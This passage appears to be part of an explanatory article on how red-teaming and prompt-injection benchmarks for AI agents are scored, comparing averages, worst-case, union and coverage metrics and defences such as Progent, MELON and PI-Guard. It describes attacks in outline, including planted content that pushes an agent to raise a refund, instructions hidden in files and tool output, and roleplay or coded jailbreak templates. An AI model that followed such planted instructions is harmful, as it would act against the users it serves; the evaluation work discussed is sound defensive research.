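Cells are rarely missing at random, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can matter. The researchers built 90 cases in which planted content is meant to change the outcome of a task an agent is already doing. In one, a buyer's evidence in a dispute is written to raise a refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99. For each case, they wrote up to six types of attack, all aimed at the same harmful outcome but targeting different beliefs. An attack might demand the larger refund outright, cite a false policy or claim that the system can't process a smaller sum.

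Only 37 of the 90 cases had a usable attack of every type. The rates below are averages over five models with no defence:

| What the attack targets | All available cases | The 37 complete cases |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| Which actions are available | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| What is currently true | 18.6% | 21.8% |
| The agent's objective | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| What an action will lead to | 13.7% | 11.3% |
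| What an observed value means | 12.4% | 12.5% |

False rules fall from first place to third, and attacks on the agent's objective from fourth to last. Zhang and colleagues had discarded attacks that could not justify the harmful outcome on their own. This removed 63 of the 270 attacks about consequences but none of the 267 on the agent's objective. The second column is the better basis for ranking the types of attack because it compares them on the same cases. But it includes far fewer cases, and a case that suits all six types may be unusual in other ways.

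### Geometric means and penalties for variation

In an ordinary average, a high rate on one surface can offset a low rate on another. Evaluators who dislike this sometimes use the geometric mean, which multiplies the n rates together and takes the nth root. On the two shared surfaces, MIRROR gets √(47 × 31), or 38.2%, and open-loop prompting gets √(63 × 24), or 38.9%. Their ordinary averages were 39% and 43.5%, so open-loop prompting's lead shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.7. GCG falls from 40% to 8.9%.

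With a geometric mean, doubling the success rate on any surface has the same effect. Going from 1% to 2% on direct queries would raise GCG's score as much as going from 40% to 80% on poisoned text. That seems odd for someone counting failures found, since the first change adds 1 success per 100 goals and the second adds 40. At rates this low, one extra success in 100 goals could also easily be due to chance.

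The geometric mean is also zero whenever the success rate on any surface is zero. TAP achieved 72% on poisoned text and 0% on direct queries, so it scores zero, the same as a method that never works. One success in 100 direct queries would have raised its score to 8.5%. Replacing the zero with a small number before multiplying makes the score depend on the number chosen, since 0.1% gives TAP a score of 2.7% and 1% gives it 8.5%. The data don't show which is closer to the truth. TAP's interval on direct queries extends to 3.7%, which would give it a score of about 16%, slightly above PAIR's 15.2%.

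Another approach is to subtract a penalty for variation:

score = mean − λ × standard deviation

The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty and has no natural value. For the shared surfaces, with a divisor of n − 1, MIRROR scores 39 − 11.3λ and open-loop prompting scores 43.5 − 27.6λ, so MIRROR moves ahead when λ passes 0.28. With a divisor of n, it moves ahead only when λ passes 0.39. An evaluator who chose λ = 0.3 would therefore rank MIRROR first with a divisor of n − 1 but open-loop prompting first with a divisor of n.

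The formula looks more objective than choosing weights, but with two surfaces it does the same thing. The mean is half the sum of the higher and lower rates, and the standard deviation with divisor n is half their difference, so the score can be rewritten as

score = (1 − λ) ÷ 2 × higher rate + (1 + λ) ÷ 2 × lower rate

Both methods have their higher rate on poisoned text. A λ of 0.39 gives that rate a weight of 0.30, the same weight at which the lead changed between MIRROR and open-loop prompting earlier. An evaluator can justify an explicit weight in terms of exposure and cost, but λ has no meaning in those terms.

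A large penalty can lower a method's score when the method improves. A method with success rates of 60% and 20% on two surfaces has a mean of 40% and a standard deviation (divisor n − 1) of 28.3 points. With λ = 1, perhaps the most obvious choice, it scores 11.7. If the developer raises only the first rate, to 80%, the mean rises to 50% and the standard deviation to 42.4 points, so the score falls to 7.6.

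In one of the summaries in *TabArena*, a method that excels on some datasets and fails on others scores higher than one that is middling throughout, because the uneven method is more likely to help when combined with others. A team assembling a set of specialist red-teaming methods might prefer uneven methods for the same reason.

### INFUSE: one average over uneven coverage

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 40 tasks, such as fixing software and organising files. The models worked by typing commands into a terminal. The attacker planted instructions where the models might read them, including in file names, file contents, settings and program output. The study used 56 attacks and recorded 26,220 runs with an attack and no defences.

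INFUSE compares target models using one fixed collection of attacks, so it doesn't rank red-teaming methods, but its averages raise the same questions as averages used for ranking. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average when scored by a language-model judge, and 15.4% when scored by fixed checks for concrete effects, such as a changed password file.

Both figures give each model equal weight, although the number of runs ranged from 94 for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 1,977 for Gemma-3-12B. Coverage also varied by task, from 12 to 19 models and from 314 to 742 runs. The last two rows below are recalculated from the published rates.

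| What gets equal weight | Language-model judge | Fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Each model (published) | 19.6% | 15.4% |
| Each run | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| Each task | 17.7% | 14.1% |

The task average is lower partly because the tasks that were easier to attack also had more runs. The first 20 tasks in the published list averaged 23.6% with about 716 runs each, and the other 20 averaged 11.7% with about 535. (The run counts listed for the tasks add up to 25,021, about 1,200 short of the total, so these comparisons are approximate.)

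All three averages are within two points of each other under either scorer, but the underlying results vary widely. Under the judge, success ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models and from 4.6% to 51.6% across tasks. The averages are close because high and low results happened to balance in much the same way under each set of weights.

The two scorers disagree more than their averages suggest. GPT-5.4 looks safer than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo under the judge (12.6% vs. 16.8% attack success) but much less safe under the fixed checks (19.6% vs. 7.5%). The judge tends to count runs as successes when a model began to follow the attacker but didn't produce the expected effect. The fixed checks sometimes count an ordinary action that resembles the attack. The judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs that people labelled as compromised, in a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases.

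Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest of the 19 rates under the judge, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues say that a spending limit cut its runs short and that the figure should not be read as robustness. The average still gives it the same weight as every other rate, and would be 20.5% without it.

INFUSE's software labels everything the agent reads with one of 12 surface types, so its logs could be used to break down the results by surface, but the main results are broken down by model, task and kind of harm instead. Each attack ran only on tasks with a suitable place to plant it, so a surface found in many tasks probably has more influence on the 19.6% average than one found in few, though readers can't tell how much from the average alone.

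The choice of cases can change an average far more than the weighting did. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences with 20 of the attacks on up to ten tasks, which they chose because agents were especially vulnerable there. On this subset, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time with no defence and 14.3% when the agent's prompt included repeated reminders to ignore instructions in files and output. The defence therefore cut success by about three quarters on the same cases, but comparing the 14.3% with the benchmark-wide 19.6% would make it look weak.

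### A defence that helped in only one environment

Zhang and colleagues also tested Progent, a defence that limits which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. Averaged over five models, it lowered attack success only from 17.0% to 15.4%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 0.6, so a reader would reasonably conclude that Progent does little against these attacks. Splitting the cases by environment gives a different picture:

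| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 14.8% | 6.4% | 92.1% | 43.6% |
| Software project | 23.4% | 25.1% | 97.4% | 89.7% |
| Online marketplace | 12.7% | 13.6% | 96.1% | 88.4% |

With the defence, attack success more than halved in the office environment and rose slightly in the other two. Any average with substantial weight on all three environments would hide this difference. Weighting them equally, for example, gives 17.0% without the defence and 15.0% with it, very close to the pooled figures.

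The fall in the office environment is less impressive because the agents also completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks there. An agent that can't send emails can't carry out an attack that requires sending one. Zhang and colleagues checked two of the models and found that Progent stopped only 6% to 8% of the harmful calls the agents tried to make. Most of the attacks used tools the task required and changed an amount or a recipient, which is hard to catch by limiting tools.

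A defence's effect can vary just as much between types of attack. DRIFT's injection filter, which removes suspicious passages before the agent reads them, lowered the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%. The rate fell from 15.0% to 2.4% for attacks on the agent's objective, but only from 18.6% to 12.1% for false claims about the current situation, which read more like ordinary data. A benchmark made up mostly of attacks on the objective would have made the filter look more effective.

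In all three environments, the planted content reached the agent through tool outputs, such as an email, a comment on a software project or a buyer's evidence, so comparing the environments does not compare attack surfaces. They also differed in their tasks, tools, attackers and kinds of harm, any of which could explain why Progent's effect varied. Isolating the effect of the channel would take an identical-payload test like the one by Sakib and colleagues.

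## Worst-case, best-case and union scores

An evaluator can report the minimum, the maximum or the union instead of averaging over surfaces. In an invented example, a tester tries one method on the same ten attack goals through three surfaces.

| Surface | Goals achieved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User message | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Email | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |
| Image | 7, 8 | 20% |

The mean is 33%, the minimum is 20% and the maximum is 40%. The union, which is the share of goals achieved on at least one surface, is 80% (goals 1 to 8). It can't be lower than the highest single rate or higher than the sum of the rates. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the successes overlap, so a tester needs to try the same goals on every surface and record the result for each one.

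A method's minimum score shows where it can't be relied on. If this method finds nothing in a quick test through images, that is weak evidence that the target is safe there. The maximum shows what the method can do when the tester is free to pick the surface, and the union shows how much the tester would find by running it on all three surfaces.

The highest success rate across surfaces matters most for a target, because an attacker can choose the surface. In the tests by Sakib and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 0% of the time through tool output and 29.4% through tool descriptions. The average is 14.7%, but an attacker who knows that tool descriptions are the weaker channel has no reason to use tool output.

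The maximum score describes an attacker who uses one surface for every goal, while the union score describes one who can try every surface for each goal. Either score should cover only the surfaces that the attacker can reach. For example, a company worried about outsiders should leave out tool feedback if outsiders can't alter it.

Attackers can also choose their method. In the MIRROR comparison by Singh and colleagues, six methods tried direct queries on the same 100 cases. MIRROR had the highest success rate, 31%, and the six rates add up to 79%. At least one method therefore succeeded in between 31% and 79% of cases, and the published percentages don't allow a narrower range.

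### Six methods under five scores

These scores for the two shared surfaces, poisoned text and direct queries, are calculated from the published rates. Bold marks the best value in each column.

| Method | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Geometric mean | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 39% | **31%** | 47% | 38.2% | **0.29** |
| Open-loop prompting | **43.5%** | 24% | 63% | **38.9%** | 0.63 |
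| Prior sampling | 39% | 20% | 58% | 34.1% | 0.69 |
| PAIR | 40% | 3% | 77% | 15.2% | 1.31 |
| GCG | 40% | 1% | **79%** | 8.9% | 1.38 |
| TAP | 36% | 0% | 72% | 0% | 1.41 |

Open-loop prompting leads on the mean and geometric mean, GCG on the maximum, and MIRROR on the minimum and CV. MIRROR ranks last on the maximum. The developers of all three methods could truthfully claim first place by choosing the score after seeing the results.

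Most of these leads are also small. If we treat the methods' results as independent, the leader on the mean, minimum, maximum or geometric mean is ahead of the runner-up by at most about one standard error. Only MIRROR's lead on the CV is larger relative to its standard error.

Evaluators should therefore choose the score from the purpose, and do so before the first attack runs:

- A tester who has one tool and doesn't know where the target is weak needs a high minimum.
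- A tester who can pick the surface to suit the tool needs a high maximum.
- A team that will spend the same effort on every surface, and wants as many failures as possible, needs a high mean.
- A team that will run several methods together needs a high union.

The geometric mean is harder to match to a practical purpose. The CV measures how unevenly a method performs, which can help explain a result, but it doesn't provide a success rate to plan with.

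Methods also have to be compared on the same number of surfaces, because adding a surface can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum. Including images and the orchestrator would raise MIRROR's maximum from 47% to 97% and move it from last place to first, although nobody tested the other five methods on those surfaces.

Chance also widens the gap between the worst-case and best-case scores. If a method's true success rate is 50% on each of four surfaces, with 25 goals per surface, the lowest measured rate will average about 40% and the highest about 60%. A tester can reduce this bias by using half of the goals to find the weakest surface and the other half to measure the rate there.

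### Trying many variants of one attack

Alongside their variant sensitivity measure (the gap between the best and mean rates, divided by the best), Maple and colleagues proposed a score for what all of an attack's settings achieve together:

union coverage = requests on which at least one variant succeeds ÷ requests tested

On 100 requests from HarmBench, PAIR's best single configuration reached 69% on Mistral-7B, while running all three templates for three rounds each gave a union coverage of 88%. The last column below shows the calculated union coverage if the templates' successes were independent.

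| Rounds | Roleplay | Logical appeal | Authority endorsement | Union | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 42% | 31% | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| 3 | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% | 93% |

Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other, since a defender who fixed only the requests that the best template broke would miss many others. That is a fair warning to defenders, but weaker evidence that each template works on a different kind of request. The measured unions are no higher than they would be if the templates succeeded independently of each other, and running one template three times might break as many requests. Readers can't check this from the published figures, because each configuration had only one stream of attempts.

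The union also uses more messages. Running all three templates for one round takes as many messages to the target as running one template for three rounds, but the union achieved 48%, while each template achieved at least 53% after three rounds. A tester limited to three messages per request would have done better to refine one template.

On Mistral-7B, the best of 36 variants of bijection learning, the attack that uses a code, reached 81%, and the union coverage was 100%. The variants differed in how many worked examples the target saw and how many letters the code left unchanged. The best one left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was still in plain English. The six variants that did this broke 95 of the 100 requests between them, and the other 30 added only five. The 100% therefore mostly reflects how little Mistral-7B resists readable requests.

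The variant sensitivity also depends heavily on which settings are in the grid. It is 0.80 over all 36 variants, but 0.19 when recalculated over the six that leave the letters unchanged. Adding settings that rarely work lowers the mean and makes the attack look more sensitive, much as splitting a surface changes the CV.

Maple and colleagues ask researchers to publish the other figures beside the best rate. They consider the objection that the best rate is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do, and they accept that it describes the strongest single setting. Publishing the other figures takes little extra work if a researcher has already run the variants to find the best one.

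All of these results come from changing an attack's settings while the surface stays the same. The formulas carry over if each surface takes the place of a variant:

union coverage = goals achieved on at least one surface ÷ goals tried on every surface

In the ten-goal example, this gives 80%, and the sensitivity measure is (40 − 33.3) ÷ 40, or 0.17. The meaning changes slightly for surfaces, because an attacker can switch templates at will but may need new access to reach another surface. The MIRROR results can't be combined into a union over surfaces, because each surface had its own set of cases.

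### What extra attempts and judge errors add

A maximum or union score can't fall when a tester adds another attempt, setting or surface. Suppose each surface allows eight queries per goal. A method tested on four surfaces then has 32 chances at each goal, while one tested on two has 16, so the first would probably have the higher union score even if the methods were equally good. For a fair comparison, testers would give both methods the same total number of queries per goal and publish that number beside the score.

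Judge errors build up over surfaces and settings as they do over repeated attempts. If the false positive rate is 2%, the judge's mistakes are independent and a tester makes 36 attempts at each goal, the share of failed goals that the judge marks as successes is

1 − 0.98³⁶ = 0.52

A method that really achieved 40% of its goals would have a reported union of about 71%, because the judge would wrongly count 52% of the remaining 60% as successes. The judge's errors inflate the maximum much less. If 36 variants of a useless attack were each tried on 100 goals with this judge, the highest of the 36 success rates would average between 5% and 6%, while the union would be 52%.

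An error rate like this probably doesn't explain the bijection results. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 variants had a success rate of exactly 0%. A judge with a constant false positive rate of 2% would have marked about 30 of those 1,500 failed responses as successes. But coded requests that fail may produce garbled replies that are easy to judge, so the judge could still make more mistakes on readable ones. A 2% rate on the six variants that leave the letters unchanged would produce at least one false success for 11% of the requests that failed on all six.

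The best remedy is to check every success that contributes to the union. If a second judge also had a 2% false positive rate and made independent errors, requiring both judges to agree would reduce the 52% to about 1.4%. Two language models judging the same response may well make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller. Repeating the attack helps show whether a success was a fluke, but not whether the judge keeps misclassifying the same response.

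### Counting kinds of weakness

A method can achieve many goals by using the same trick each time. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) therefore measure coverage, the share of techniques that succeed at least once. The techniques come from PIATLAS, their catalogue of 34 ways to word a planted instruction, grouped into six classes. The benchmark fixes where the planted instruction enters, so the score measures coverage of wording, not of attack surfaces.

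A target's robustness can be defined by its worst case. For each class of technique, there is a share of scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker using only that class, and the target's robustness is the lowest of these shares. A test that omits the class the target resists least can therefore only overstate its robustness. The same reasoning applies to a test that omits an attack surface.

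In practice, testers don't have the best possible attacker. Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in 36% when the attacker was restricted to a single technique. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, so its search must have missed much of what would have worked.

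Damianakis and Psounis compared their method, AutoPI, with others, including Climbing the Hill and PIMiner, which other researchers had trained in advance. They ran the comparison on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. AutoPI can either sweep through the catalogue, writing an attack for each entry and refining those that fail, or keep refining one known attack. The success rates below are for equal amounts of compute, but the technique counts for Climbing the Hill and PIMiner come from longer runs.

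| Method | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded | Techniques with a success, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 |

The full sweep has the lowest success rate but the highest coverage. Coverage tends to grow with the number of successes, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared samples of 98 successes from each method. In these samples, the sweep covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. The sweep's lead is much smaller here, which suggests that many of its extra techniques rarely worked.

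The score may also be circular, because AutoPI works through the same catalogue that defines it. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label each successful text without knowing which method wrote it. They also measured, without using the catalogue, how different the texts were from one another. By that measure, AutoPI's sweep led on scenarios that a standard attack had failed to break. Over all scenarios, however, PIMiner matched it on one version and beat it on the other.

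The success counts against Claude Haiku 5.5, a stronger target, are too small to rank the methods. Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but AutoPI succeeded in six scenarios and its rivals in four or five.

For defences, they cite measurements from *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026). ASPIRE is an automated method that looks for new weaknesses and then develops the promising ones. He, Mitra and colleagues count each successful combination of a harmful consequence, a way of planting the instruction and a place to plant it as one unique vulnerability. They tested three defences on an agent running Gemini-3.7-Flash: Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text; PI-Guard, a trained detector; and MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task masked to find actions that don't depend on it.

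| Defence | Successful tests, AgentDojo | Successful tests, AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PI-Guard has the lowest attack success rate on both benchmarks, but MELON leaves the fewest vulnerabilities. All six ways of planting an instruction still work at least once against every defence. A vendor would probably choose PI-Guard based on success rates alone, but might choose MELON to have fewer distinct problems to fix.

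ASPIRE ran a new search under each defence, so the fall from 96 to 78 doesn't mean MELON blocked 18 specific attacks. Some of the 78 may not have been among the original 96, and another search could rank MELON and PI-Guard differently. The percentages are shares of the tests ASPIRE selected, not of a fixed list of goals.

He et al. also found that success rate and coverage can rank search methods differently. A version of ASPIRE that only developed promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 vulnerabilities, while one that only looked for new weaknesses succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The full method succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 vulnerabilities.

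Damianakis and Psounis replayed AutoPI's successful attacks unchanged against Qwen3.6-35B protected by one of three defences, Progent, DRIFT or ROPE. On the 351 scenarios that all three support, the attacks succeeded again 7.7% of the time against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. AutoPI did not adapt to the defences, so these rates are lower bounds on what it could achieve.

### The precedent in image classification

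Researchers studying adversarial examples for image classifiers faced the same choice of scores several years earlier. These examples are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. A classifier trained to resist one kind of alteration, such as tiny changes to many pixels, could still fail against another, such as a small rotation.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured a classifier's errors across several kinds of image alteration in two ways. The average error rate is the mean of its error rates on each kind. The union error rate is the share of images it gets wrong under at least one kind, as if an attacker had picked the worst kind for each image. Tramèr and Boneh considered the average better for showing trade-offs between kinds of alteration, and the union more natural for security. Maini, Wong and Kolter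 (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, made a similar distinction in training, using either every kind of altered image or whichever kind fooled the classifier most.

Using several methods also helped to expose weak tests. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. A classifier gets credit for an image only if all four fail. Of the more than 50 classifiers tested from published papers, all but two had lower accuracy under attack than originally reported, and for 13 the accuracy was more than 10% lower.

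AutoAttack was designed to compare defences. Its four attacks all alter pixels within the same limits, so it takes a union over methods, not surfaces. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made it the standard test for *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers. They also invited attacks tailored to particular defences, because developers might otherwise build defences that beat only AutoAttack.

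Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Some attacks are harder for any classifier to resist, so they used a competitiveness ratio:

100 × accuracy under an attack ÷ best achievable accuracy under that attack

Training a classifier specifically against each attack gave an estimate of the best achievable accuracy. One classifier had the highest average ratio, 67.76, and a different one had the highest worst-case ratio, which was only 3.30. Every classifier did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

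Their other metric, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy can change between attacks of similar difficulty, so lower is better. The classifier with the best worst-case ratio had a stability constant of 4,947. Another had a constant of only 1.75 but was not robust, with a worst-case ratio of 2.47.

MultiRobustBench also compares targets, but its ratio suggests a way to allow for difficult surfaces when comparing red-teaming methods. Dividing each method's success rate by the best rate on that surface gives these scores for four of the methods in the MIRROR comparison:

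| Method | Poisoned text | Direct query | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 59% | 100% | **80%** | 59% |
| Open-loop prompting | 80% | 77% | 79% | **77%** |
| Prior sampling | 73% | 65% | 69% | 65% |
| GCG | 100% | 3% | 52% | 3% |

MIRROR had the highest minimum in the earlier table, but open-loop prompting has the highest in this one. Direct queries were hard for every method, so open-loop prompting's 24% there is respectable by comparison, while MIRROR's 47% on poisoned text is well below GCG's 79%. These scores depend on which methods are in the table. Adding one that achieved 60% on direct queries would lower MIRROR's minimum to 52% and open-loop prompting's to 40%, and MIRROR would lead again even though neither method's results had changed.
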